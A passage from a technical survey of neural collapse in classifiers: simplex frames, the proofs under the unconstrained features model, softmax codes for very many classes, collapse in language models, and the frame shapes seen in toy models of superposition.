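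Koromilas and colleagues found the opposite for some of their networks. They froze the trained layers and fitted a new linear classifier for each of eight other image datasets. The average score was 67.0 after cross-entropy training, 70.7 after training with NONL and 54.6 with a fixed simplex. On the dataset of car models, the scores were 25.9, 38.1 and 9.8. In their CIFAR measurements, both NONL and the fixed simplex had produced much stronger collapse than cross-entropy, so the degree of collapse alone cannot explain why NONL improved transfer and the fixed simplex worsened it. Koromilas and colleagues also warn that collapsed features may do badly when the new task is to divide an old class into finer ones, which is the case Hui and colleagues tested.

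In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute part of this forgetting to neural collapse. Once the weight vectors line up with the current class means, training changes the features only within the space that those means span. After a switch to new classes, the means of the old ones soon have almost no component in that space. The differences that still separate the old classes lie outside it, where weight decay shrinks their means by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step (η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay).

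The usual remedy is replay, which mixes a small store of old examples into the new training data. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that even a small store keeps the features of old classes separable, so a new linear classifier trained on old data can still tell the classes apart. But the network's own classifier still makes mistakes on them. The few stored examples collapse to their class means, which removes the spread needed to place the boundary between two classes. Many boundaries then separate the stored examples perfectly but misclassify other pictures from the same classes. Across the datasets and architectures they tried, the gap in accuracy between the new classifier and the network's own disappeared only when the store held nearly all the old data.

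## Why does training a classifier produce a simplex?

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between a picture's scores. A component shared by all n weight vectors adds the same amount to every score, so it uses up some of the vectors' length without changing the loss. When lengths are limited, the loss is lower if the shared component is removed and the remaining parts are scaled up to use the available length. For n orthogonal vectors of equal length, removing the shared component leaves a simplex. This is why training does not produce orthogonal weight vectors even when there are enough dimensions for them.

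### Treating the features as free variables

To turn this into a proof, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed ignoring every layer except the last. Its *unconstrained features model* treats the feature vector of each training picture as a free variable, so training adjusts the features directly, together with the last layer's weights and biases. The problem then depends on the pictures only through their labels.

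The unconstrained features model assumes that the features can take any values. The rationale is that large networks can approximate any continuous function, so they should be able to put the features of finitely many distinct pictures wherever the loss is lowest. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) checked this by training networks on random labels, which have nothing to do with what the pictures show, and found that the networks still collapsed. But the model defines features only for the training set, so it cannot predict anything about new pictures.

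Once the network classifies every picture correctly, longer vectors always lower the loss, so something must limit their length. In real training, weight decay does this. It acts on the weights of all layers and not directly on the features, but Zhu and colleagues point out that small weights also keep the features short if the inputs are bounded.

### The proof for cross-entropy

Suppose that each class has one picture, with feature vector hᵢ, that there are no biases, and that ‖wᵢ‖² and ‖hᵢ‖² are at most E. The proof follows Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, with a shorter final step. The loss on the picture from class i is

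log(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(⟨wⱼ, hᵢ⟩ − ⟨wᵢ, hᵢ⟩)).

By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least its value at the average. The exponential is convex, so the sum above is at least (n − 1)exp(−gᵢ), where gᵢ is the correct score minus the average wrong score. The function log(1 + (n − 1)e^(−x)) is also convex, so applying Jensen's inequality again shows that the average loss over the classes is at least log(1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)), where g is the average of the gᵢ.

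How large can g be? Let w̄ be the mean of the weight vectors. Then gᵢ equals n/(n − 1) times ⟨wᵢ − w̄, hᵢ⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g = Σ⟨wᵢ − w̄, hᵢ⟩/(n − 1) ≤ √(Σ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²) √(Σ‖hᵢ‖²)/(n − 1) ≤ nE/(n − 1).

The last step holds because Σ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² = Σ‖wᵢ‖² − n‖w̄‖², which is at most nE. Therefore

average loss ≥ log(1 + (n − 1)exp(−nE/(n − 1))).

Equality requires w̄ = 0 and a squared length of E for every vector. It also requires each hᵢ to be the same positive multiple of wᵢ, and since the lengths agree, hᵢ = wᵢ. Equality in the first use of Jensen's inequality requires all the wrong scores of a picture to be equal. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the n − 1 wrong scores add up to −E, and each is −E/(n − 1). Dividing by E gives overlaps of −1/(n − 1), so the vectors form a simplex ETF, which exists whenever n ≤ d + 1.

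With m pictures per class, we can divide the training set into m groups with one picture of every class in each. The bound holds for each group, and equality forces hᵢ = wᵢ in all of them, so every picture of a class has the same features. Biases cancel out of the average gap, so they don't change the bound, but they must all be equal for it to be reached. The proof therefore derives both the collapse within classes and the simplex. In the original derivation, Papyan and colleagues assumed that the variation within classes was already vanishing and showed that the simplex is then the arrangement with the lowest error rate.

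### Ten classes

Take n = 10 and E = 9. The table compares the simplex with two other arrangements of vectors of length 3.

| Features | Weight vectors | Correct score | Each wrong score | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Simplex | 9 | −1 | 10 | 0.00041 |
| Orthogonal | Simplex | 8.54 | −0.95 | 9.49 | 0.00068 |
| Orthogonal | Orthogonal | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.00111 |

All three arrangements classify every picture correctly, but the loss of the fully orthogonal arrangement is 2.7 times that of the simplex. The middle row shows the arrangement that ReLU features allow. The loss depends on signed overlap, as in Rankin's bound, rather than on coherence.

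### Penalties and other limits on length

The proof also works when weight decay, which is a penalty, replaces the fixed limit. The Cauchy–Schwarz step uses only the sums of the squared lengths, so limiting their averages is enough. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses limits of this kind. If the averages are E_W for the weights and E_H for the features, E becomes √(E_W E_H). Zhu and colleagues add a penalty of λ_W/2 times the sum of the squared lengths of the weights plus λ_H/2 times the same sum for the features. This penalty is at least n√(mλ_Wλ_H) times E. The strength of the penalty therefore determines the best value of E, and for any E above zero the best arrangement is a simplex. If n√(mλ_Wλ_H) is 1 or more, the penalty outweighs any gain, and all weights and features are zero at the optimum.

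The type of limit on the features matters more than its strength. Fang and colleagues prove that the simplex does not emerge if the limit uses a sum of q-th powers of the features' entries, for any q other than 2. Setting q = 2 limits ordinary length, which treats all directions alike, while other values of q favour some directions.

### Squared error

Squared error sets a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Mixon and colleagues ran gradient descent on this loss without weight decay, from small random starting values. The smaller the starting values, the closer the runs came to

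WᵀW = √m(I − J/n), hᵢ = wᵢ/√m for every picture of class i, and bᵢ = 1/n,

where J is the matrix of ones. The first equation describes a simplex. The score of class j for a picture of class i is then entry (j, i) of I − J/n, plus 1/n. That is exactly 1 or 0, so the loss is zero.

Many other arrangements also have zero loss. As with separate encoders and decoders, we can stretch the features along one axis and shrink the weight vectors to match without changing any score. If d ≥ n, we can also add to each feature a different vector orthogonal to all the weight vectors, so that the features of pictures in the same class no longer coincide. Minimising the squared error is therefore not enough to produce collapse, which must also depend on the starting point.

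Mixon and colleagues show how. They call attention to states in which every feature is already wᵢ/√m and the weight vectors sum to zero. Near the origin, to a good approximation, the part of the weights and features that fits this pattern grows exponentially, while the rest stays about as small as it began. If training starts exactly in such a state, it never leaves it, and each non-zero eigenvalue λ of WᵀW follows

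λ′ = 2λ(√m − λ).

Each eigenvalue that starts non-zero rises to √m and stops there. If n − 1 eigenvalues start non-zero, they all end up equal, and the result is a simplex. The behavior of a run that starts only near such a state was left open.

For a classifier without biases, a conserved quantity fills much of this gap. Let H be the matrix whose columns are all the feature vectors. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps HHᵀ − WWᵀ constant, so if it is close to zero at the start, it stays close to zero. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this kind of balance to argue informally that the features end up with rank n. It also determines the angles. If HHᵀ = WWᵀ and the loss reaches zero, then WᵀH equals the table Y of target scores, and

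(WᵀW)² = WᵀHHᵀW = YYᵀ = mI.

The weight vectors are orthogonal, since WᵀW = √m I. Squared error compares each score with a fixed target, so a shared component is useful unless a bias can replace it. The class means are also orthogonal, and they form a simplex once we subtract their mean.

### Can gradient descent find the minimum?

The loss is not convex because it depends on products of weights and features, so gradient descent might get stuck in a poor local minimum. For cross-entropy with weight decay, however, Zhu and colleagues prove that every local minimum is global if d > n. At every other stationary point, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids such points.

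The proof compares the problem with a convex one. Apart from the biases, the cross-entropy term depends only on the table of scores Z = WᵀH. For a given Z, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) is the sum of the singular values of Z, which is a convex function of Z. If a stationary point is not optimal for the convex problem, some move in a direction orthogonal to all the weight vectors reduces the loss. Such a direction exists because d > n.

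This suggests that the choice of optimiser should matter little, which fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who saw collapse with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature. Weights and means align poorly under AdamW, but this is compatible with the theorem, because AdamW applies weight decay separately and so does not minimise the penalised loss that the theorem covers.

Without weight decay, the loss has no minimum, because the vectors can always grow longer. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) cites a result by Ji and colleagues that, in this case, the directions of the vectors approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. A point can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin.

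Even where the minimum is a simplex, the loss may push towards it only weakly. In *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fixed all features and weight vectors at length 1 and multiplied the scores by a constant. With a constant of 64, which is typical in face recognition, their networks reached 100% training accuracy, but the classes were less compact and less well separated than at moderate values. The bound explains this. For ten orthogonal classes and a constant of 64, the loss is already about 10⁻²⁷, so almost no gradient is left to improve the angles.

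### Binary and ordinary cross-entropy

Binary cross-entropy treats an n-way choice as n separate yes-or-no questions, comparing each score with zero instead of with the other scores. Li, Xiao and Shen (2025) prove in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* that the minimisers of this loss with weight decay have the same simplex geometry.

The two losses constrain the biases differently. Adding the same number to every bias doesn't change ordinary cross-entropy, so without a penalty on the biases their common value is arbitrary. Binary cross-entropy has a single best common value, which places the threshold between the correct scores and the wrong ones. In the example with ten classes, the simplex gives scores of 9 and −1, and the best common bias is about −5.1, which shifts the scores to 3.9 and −6.1. In Li and colleagues' experiments, binary cross-entropy led to collapse faster than ordinary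 cross-entropy.

### How free are the features?

The best evidence for the model is that it predicted minority collapse, described in the previous section. Fang and colleagues first found the effect by solving the model numerically for classes of unequal size. They then trained a VGG network on seven large and three small classes from CIFAR-10, and the weight vectors of the small classes merged at close to the predicted imbalance.

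The model's weak point is that it penalizes features only for their length, so separating cats from dogs adds no more to the penalty than separating cats from lorries. In a real network, the penalty falls on the weights of the earlier layers, which may need to be larger to separate similar pictures. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) reports that Jacot and colleagues raised this objection and added that gradient descent moves free features differently from the features of a full network. The uneven angles between related classes in segmentation are what we would expect if the extra penalty for separating similar classes matters.

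### Several layers and lower rank

Collapse often extends to earlier layers, which researchers call *deep neural collapse*. We can study it by treating the features at some earlier layer as free variables and keeping the last L weight matrices, with a ReLU between each pair and weight decay on all of them. Work on this deeper model uses squared error without biases, so collapse means orthogonal class means. Collapse is optimal for L = 2, and *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) proves that it is also optimal for two classes at any depth.

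Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2024 that deep neural collapse is not optimal for larger problems. With at least three layers and ten classes, or four layers and six classes, they constructed a solution with a lower loss.

Weight decay on many layers favours low rank. If L matrices multiply together to produce a singular value s, the penalty is smallest when each contributes s^(1/L), and it is then proportional to s^(2/L). For L = 4, one singular value of 4 has the same penalty as two singular values of 1. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive s, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. Orthogonal class means have the full rank n in every layer, but earlier layers can use a lower rank because the last ReLU can restore it, just as it turns the Gram matrix of the three vectors at 120°, which has rank 2, into the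 identity, which has rank 3.

For ten classes, the construction assigns each class one of the ten pairs of five points. The middle layers have one unit per point, and a class activates the two units of its pair. These class means have rank 5, and two of them overlap by 1/2 if their pairs share a point and by 0 otherwise. The last hidden layer has one unit per pair. Each unit gives the two points in its pair a weight of −1 and the other three a weight of +1, then adds up the weights of the two active points. The sum is −2 for the unit's own class, 0 for the six classes that share one point with it, and 2 for the three that share none. The table of these sums across all units and classes still has rank 5. After the ReLU sets the −2s to 0, the table has rank 10, which is enough to tell all the classes apart.

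The class means in the last hidden layer do not form a simplex either. After centring, their cosines are about 0.05 and −0.43, whereas in a simplex they would all be −0.11. However, Súkeník and colleagues prove that each class still collapses to a single point in that layer at every optimum of the deeper model.

Gradient descent does find these low-rank solutions. In a ResNet with five extra layers, trained with the usual form of weight decay on all weights, the class means in the third extra layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST, instead of 10. These runs used very strong weight decay, 0.08 and 0.04, compared with the 0.0005 Zhu and colleagues used with cross-entropy. In the deeper model, weak weight decay and wide layers often led to full-rank collapse, even though its loss is higher than that of the low-rank solutions. So when deep neural collapse appears in such networks,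 it seems to be because of the path training takes, not because it is the best solution.

### Residual networks and transformers

A layer with zero weights in an ordinary network discards its input. In a ResNet, and in the transformers behind language models, each block adds its output to its input, so a block with zero weights passes the features on unchanged. Extra depth then need not add to the penalty on the weights, and the pressure towards low rank disappears.

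Depth can reduce the weight penalty for producing the features almost to zero. Suppose a network with L blocks has to multiply a number by e^a, and each block multiplies it by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight. For large L, x = a/L is enough, and the squared weights add up to only L(a/L)² = a²/L. In a 2025 paper, Súkeník and colleagues extend this to whole training sets. Successive groups of blocks each move one training example along a smooth path to its target, and the total weight penalty falls towards zero as L grows.

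The best weights of a very deep network therefore give nearly the same last-layer features as the unconstrained model. The theorem applies to ResNets and transformers trained on classes of equal size, with a normalisation step that fixes the length of the features. For cross-entropy and squared error, the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is the network's depth.

This version has one weight matrix per block (in transformers, this excludes the attention layers). The more common design has two in succession, so the block in the example multiplies by 1 + x². This means x has to be √(a/L), and the sum of the squared weights no longer shrinks as L grows. Collapse is then optimal in the limit only if weight decay in all layers but the last gets weaker as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which constant weight decay prevents collapse.

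The theorem describes the best possible weights but does not prove that gradient descent finds them. However, in experiments on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks came closer to neural collapse as depth increased.

Predicting the next word is different because the same text can continue in several ways, so it has no single correct label. The optimal features still approach those of an unconstrained model, but that model's optimum depends on how often each continuation occurs and is generally not a simplex.

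## What shape appears when there are more classes than a simplex can hold?

A simplex with n corners has a Gram matrix of rank n − 1, so it fits into d dimensions only if n ≤ d + 1. Many classifiers have far more classes than that. A language model predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) has one class for each token in its fixed vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, put the vocabularies of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 at about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens, many times the dimension of their feature vectors. Face recognition systems treat each person as a class, and some retrieval systems treat each document as one.

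### Softmax codes

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the shape that replaces the simplex under one common training method. In this method, all features and weight vectors have length 1, there are no biases, and the network divides its scores by a small constant τ, the temperature, before computing cross-entropy.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For three points, it is a triangle. Given n unit vectors, let δ be the smallest distance from any one of them to the convex hull of the others. A *softmax code* is a set of n unit vectors for which δ is as large as possible.

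Cross-entropy leads to this definition when the temperature is low. The loss on a picture of class i with features h is

log(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−⟨wᵢ − wⱼ, h⟩/τ)),

where ⟨wᵢ − wⱼ, h⟩ is the margin of class i over class j. If the smallest margin in the whole training set is m > 0, the total loss lies between two fixed multiples of e^(−m/τ). As τ approaches zero, any arrangement with a smaller m becomes worse by an ever larger factor, so the best arrangement is one that maximises m.

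For fixed weight vectors, the largest possible value of class i's smallest margin is the distance from wᵢ to the convex hull of the other weight vectors. Any point p in the hull is a weighted average of the other wⱼ, so ⟨wᵢ − p, h⟩ is a weighted average of the margins and is at least the smallest of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at most ‖wᵢ − p‖, so the smallest margin cannot exceed the distance from wᵢ to the hull. To reach that distance, we take p to be the nearest point of the hull and let h point from p towards wᵢ. The plane through p perpendicular to h then has the whole hull on the side away from wᵢ, so every margin is at least ‖wᵢ − p‖. Maximising the smallest margin over all classes therefore means maximising δ.

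This also makes all pictures of a class share the same features, unless the class is further from the hull of the others than δ requires. Jiang and colleagues call such a class a *rattler*, because its features can move a little without reducing the smallest margin.

The softmax code is a regular polygon in the plane and a simplex ETF whenever n ≤ d + 1. For d + 2 to 2d classes, the largest possible δ is 1, and any n corners of the orthoplex achieve it.

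### Distance to the nearest class

If the features of each class equal its weight vector, the smallest margin is 1 − α, where α is the largest signed overlap. Maximising this margin means arranging the weight vectors on the sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. This is the Tammes problem, which goes back to a 1930 botany paper on the openings in pollen grains, and its solutions are called spherical codes.

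Setting the features equal to the weights is only one option, so δ is at least 1 − α for any set of vectors, and the earlier results on nearly orthogonal vectors apply here. Adding random sign vectors one at a time gives a million vectors in 512 dimensions with no overlap above 0.24, which guarantees a smallest margin of at least 0.76. No arrangement of more than 513 classes can have a smallest margin above 1. A face recognition system can therefore add a great many people with little loss of margin. Jiang and colleagues also conclude, from their own bound, that d only has to grow roughly like the logarithm of n.

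Jiang and colleagues prove that, when neither problem's solutions have rattlers, the features always equal the weights at the optimum if and only if the set of softmax codes is the same as the set of spherical codes. They conjecture that the two sets always coincide, and prove it for d = 2 and for n ≤ d + 1.

### Up to twice as many classes as dimensions

Alcala and colleagues extended this to d + 2 ≤ n ≤ 2d, proving that the softmax codes in this range are exactly the sets in which no two vectors have a positive inner product. One direction has a short proof. If wᵢ has no positive inner product with any other vector, the convex hull of the others lies in the half-space ⟨z, wᵢ⟩ ≤ 0, which is at distance 1 from wᵢ.

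The other direction uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 or more points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. If both hulls contain the origin, then so does the hull of all the vectors except wᵢ, and wᵢ is at distance at most 1 from that hull. If wᵢ also has a positive overlap with some wⱼ, the hull includes the segment from the origin to wⱼ, part of which is less than 1 away from wᵢ. If the origin is not in both hulls, let v be their common point nearest to it. Since v is a weighted average of the vectors in each group, at least one vector w satisfies ⟨w, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖², so ‖w − v‖² ≤ 1 − ‖v‖² < 1. The hull of the group that does not include w also contains v, so δ is below 1.

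In three dimensions, four classes form a tetrahedron with δ = 4/3. Adding a fifth class lowers δ to 1, and adding a sixth completes the octahedron and leaves δ at 1. Five classes have many softmax codes, because three of the vectors can move along the equator between the other two.

Cross-entropy still differs between these codes at any positive temperature. If τ = 0.2 and the features equal the weights, the average loss is 0.0167 for a triangular bipyramid, where the three vectors on the equator are evenly spaced, and 0.0214 for an octahedron with one corner missing. At low temperature, most of the loss comes from the pairs with the smallest margin, which are orthogonal. The bipyramid has six of these pairs and the incomplete octahedron has eight.

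In general, Alcala and colleagues prove that the softmax codes with the lowest loss consist of n − d regular simplices in mutually orthogonal subspaces. At low enough temperatures, one simplex is as large as possible and the others are antipodal pairs, while at high enough temperatures the simplices are as equal in size as possible. For six classes in four dimensions, a tetrahedron and an antipodal pair have a lower loss than two triangles at τ = 0.2 (0.0203 against 0.0211), but a higher one at τ = 1 (0.937 against 0.936). This comparison includes only softmax codes. It is still an open question which arrangement is best overall at a positive temperature.

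### The Grassmannian proposal

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, proposed a different generalisation, in which the weight vectors approach a Grassmannian frame. Such a frame has the lowest possible coherence, which is the largest absolute overlap between two vectors. Their theorem, however, shows that gradient descent on the unconstrained features model minimises the largest signed overlap as weight decay vanishes.

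The two criteria already give different solutions for four classes in the plane. Gao and colleagues describe the solution as a cross, the four corners of a square. Its coherence is 1, whereas the actual Grassmannian frame consists of four lines 45° apart, with a coherence of 0.71. Whichever way we point the vectors along those lines, two of them will be 45° apart. With features equal to the weights, the smallest margin would be 0.29, compared with 1 for the cross. The theorem therefore describes a spherical code. Its proof also assumes that all the vectors end up equally long.

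### Networks with too few dimensions

To test their prediction, Jiang and colleagues narrowed the last hidden layer of a ResNet to 10 dimensions and trained it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. At low temperatures, the features of each class converged to their mean, the means aligned with the weight vectors, and δ approached the best value found by a numerical search. They saw the same trends with two other architectures, with 200 classes in 10 dimensions, and with 10,000 faces in 512 dimensions.

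Fixed lengths were essential. When Jiang and colleagues used weight decay instead, with 30 classes in two dimensions, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven spacing. The unconstrained features model gave the same result, so the network's limited capacity was not the cause. The unequal lengths are also evidence against Gao and colleagues' assumption that the lengths are equal.

In a softmax code with more than d + 1 classes, some classes are closer together than others, so it matters which class gets which position. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional features on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The weight vectors formed a square, and cats and dogs were neighbours in all five runs. They then fixed the weights in each of the three possible arrangements. Test accuracy was 91.9% and 92.1% with cats and dogs as neighbours, but 90.0% with them at opposite corners. With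 six classes in the plane, the best of three arrangements was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect when they assigned the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random to fixed directions in six dimensions. Over ten assignments, test accuracy varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the architecture. In six dimensions, ten class directions can be mutually orthogonal apart from a few pairs, so the choice of assignment matters less than it does in the plane.

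If the classifier weights end up parallel to the class means, a network may not need to learn the weights separately. Jiang and colleagues replaced the weights with a running average of the class means and got about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet18 that recognizes 10,000 faces, this removes 31% of the trainable parameters.

### Collapse in language models

Large vocabularies, short training, unequal token frequencies and ambiguous continuations hinder collapse in language models. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than half of its sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so no network can predict the next token correctly every time.

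They trained 230 small language models on these stories, with 29,233 tokens as classes and feature vectors of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. They grouped the features by the token that came next. In larger models and with longer training, the features in each group varied less relative to the distances between the group means. The means also spread more evenly over the sphere, and the models more often predicted the token whose mean was nearest. But the weight vectors did not align with the means, and the overlaps between means became more variable in larger models.

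The average overlap fell to about 0.001, but this is weak evidence of an ordered arrangement, because centred means of equal length have an average overlap of −1/(n − 1) however they are arranged.

Models closer to collapse also had lower loss on new text. Larger models might do better on both measures, so Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data. Across these copies, the evenness of the means and the agreement with the nearest mean each accounted for about 49% of the variance in loss on new text, and the variation within groups accounted for 19%. Model size cannot explain these correlations, but some copies may have trained more successfully and improved in every respect. The copies were also small and were trained on the data only once.

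### Several possible next tokens

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives the predictions of the unconstrained features model when a text has several continuations. It treats each distinct context (the text so far) as one item with its own free feature vector, and records which tokens follow it in the training data. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of these continuations, which is above zero.

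To approach that limit, the difference between the scores of two tokens that both follow a context must equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, which is finite. A token that never follows the context should have probability zero, so its score must keep falling further behind the others. As weight decay vanishes, this gap grows without limit and determines the directions of all the vectors. The directions therefore depend on which tokens follow each context, but not on how often they do. The vectors for two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing the same way, and any difference in frequencies affects only a component that stays finite.

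The weight vectors of the tokens again form a simplex ETF in the perfectly symmetric case, where every possible set of k tokens follows exactly one context. Each context vector then points along the sum of its k token vectors. With four tokens and k = 2, the token vectors form a tetrahedron. The six context vectors point to the midpoints of its edges, which are the corners of an octahedron.

The simplex is distorted when some tokens follow more distinct contexts than others. Suppose there are three tokens and each context has only one continuation. If each token follows equally many contexts, all overlaps are −0.5. If the first token follows ten different contexts and the others one each, the theory gives the two rare tokens an overlap of −0.06. With 100 contexts for the first token, their overlap is +0.46, and as the imbalance grows further, the rare tokens' vectors merge, as in minority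 collapse. Only the number of different contexts matters here, so repeating a context doesn't change the limit.

Real text is also uneven in a more informative way, because related words follow similar contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". They approximated the growing part of the scores by a table with a 1 wherever a token can follow a context and a 0 elsewhere, minus each context's average. The table's largest singular value corresponds to a direction separating plants from animals, and the second largest to one mainly separating mammals from other animals. Related words therefore cluster, whereas a simplex would place "dog" as far from "cat" as from "tulip". In a version of the model with squared error, directions with larger singular values develop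 first, so broad categories appear before finer ones.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues compared the theory with a four-layer transformer trained on simplified stories until its loss almost reached the entropy limit. The overlaps between its token vectors, and between its context vectors, closely resembled the predicted pattern. However, the network had 128 dimensions for 104 tokens, and the theory assumes that d is at least about n, so it covers ambiguous and unequal continuations but not a shortage of dimensions. The theory of softmax codes covers that shortage, but it assumes equally common classes and a single correct label. Large language models have ambiguous and unequal continuations as well as too few dimensions, so neither theory predicts their geometry.

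## Which arrangements in toy models of superposition are equiangular tight frames?

The toy model of superposition is small enough that we can check each shape in its geometry individually. Elhage and colleagues trained a version with n = 400 features and d = 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. In each run, all features were equally important and equally sparse.

### The shapes

"Toy Models of Superposition" estimates how many features each network stores. A stored feature has a vector of length about 1 and an ignored feature has one of length close to 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the dimension d by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature. As sparsity increases, this ratio falls with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs, an arrangement that persists over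 a wide range of sparsity.

For single features, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature orthogonal to all others has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons, 3/8 for square antiprisms and 0 for ignored features. (A square antiprism is a box with a square base whose top face has been turned by 45°.) Many of these shapes lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues themselves found the pattern almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly peculiar to the toy model.

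The fractions are what we would expect from tight frames. If n unit vectors form a tight frame for d dimensions, then WWᵀ = (n/d)I, so

Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² = wᵢᵀWWᵀwᵢ = n/d, and therefore Dᵢ = d/n.

Here n is the number of vectors in a single shape and d is the dimension of its subspace, such as 4 and 3 for a tetrahedron. Conversely, if n unit vectors in d dimensions all have D = d/n, their squared overlaps add up to n²/d. This is the minimum from the proof of the Welch bound, so the vectors form a tight frame. The fractions are therefore good evidence of tightness, but not of equal angles.

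The table classifies the five shapes, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The last two rows are alternative ways to place six vectors in three dimensions.

| Shape | n | d | d/n | Largest signed overlap | Coherence | Welch bound | Tight | Equiangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
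| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | yes | yes |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.612 | yes | no |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.333 | 0.805 | 0.488 | at one height | no |
| Three antipodal pairs | 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.447 | yes | no |
| Icosahedral axes | 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | yes | yes |

Of the shapes that training produced, only the antipodal pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron are ETFs, and all three are simplices. When n = d + 1, every tight frame of unit vectors is equiangular. Its Gram matrix is n/d times a projection of rank n − 1, which has the form I − uuᵀ for some unit vector u. Since every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is 1, the entries of u all have the same absolute value, and so do the overlaps. With more vectors, a tight frame can have unequal angles. The pentagon and the antiprism have too many vectors to be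 equiangular, because there can be at most three equiangular lines in the plane and six in three dimensions.

The square antiprism is tight only if its two squares lie at heights ±h with h² = 1/3, and the table gives the values for that height. The antiprism that solves the Tammes problem for eight points, and so minimizes the largest signed overlap, is flatter, with h² = 0.261. Its largest signed overlap is also 0.261, and its features have D = 0.366 instead of 0.375.

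Even the simplices are ETFs only within their own subspaces. Ten tetrahedra in mutually orthogonal subspaces give 40 vectors in 30 dimensions. These vectors form a tight frame, but their coherence is 0.333, while the Welch bound is 0.092. Thirty antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions have a coherence of 1, against a Welch bound of 0.130. Ivanitskiy and colleagues accordingly write that the learned vectors resemble an ETF only "in certain cases".

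### One active feature

Minimising the loss is not the same as minimising coherence. Suppose that all stored vectors have length 1, the biases are zero, and only feature i is active, with value x. The network then reproduces feature i exactly and outputs ReLU(x⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩) for every other feature j. The squared error is therefore x² times the sum of the squares of the positive inner products between wᵢ and the other stored vectors. Elhage and colleagues compare minimising this error to the Thomson problem of spreading repelling charges over a sphere.

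On inputs with a single active feature, the error is zero whenever no overlap is positive, whatever the coherence. This is possible for up to 2d features.

For six features in three dimensions, three antipodal pairs have the highest possible coherence, but they have no positive overlaps and so no error. The six icosahedral axes form an ETF, which has the lowest possible coherence, but their error is higher. Whichever way we point the six vectors along these axes, at least five of the 15 pairs have a positive overlap of 0.447, because with fewer the squared length of the vectors' sum would be negative. With five positive pairs and x uniform between 0 and 1, the expected error is 1/9, or 0.111, compared with 0.167 if we store three features orthogonally and read out the other three as zero. A negative bias could reduce the ETF's error, but could not make it lower than that of the antipodal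 pairs.

This also suggests why the networks break up into small shapes. By the earlier classification of optimal sets, if n vectors in d dimensions have no positive overlaps and n is between d + 2 and 2d, the vectors split into orthogonal blocks. At least n − d of these blocks have one more vector than they have dimensions. In 30 dimensions, 40 features therefore form at least ten such blocks, and ten tetrahedra are one solution. For 45 features, 15 triangles are a solution, and for 60 the only solution is 30 antipodal pairs.

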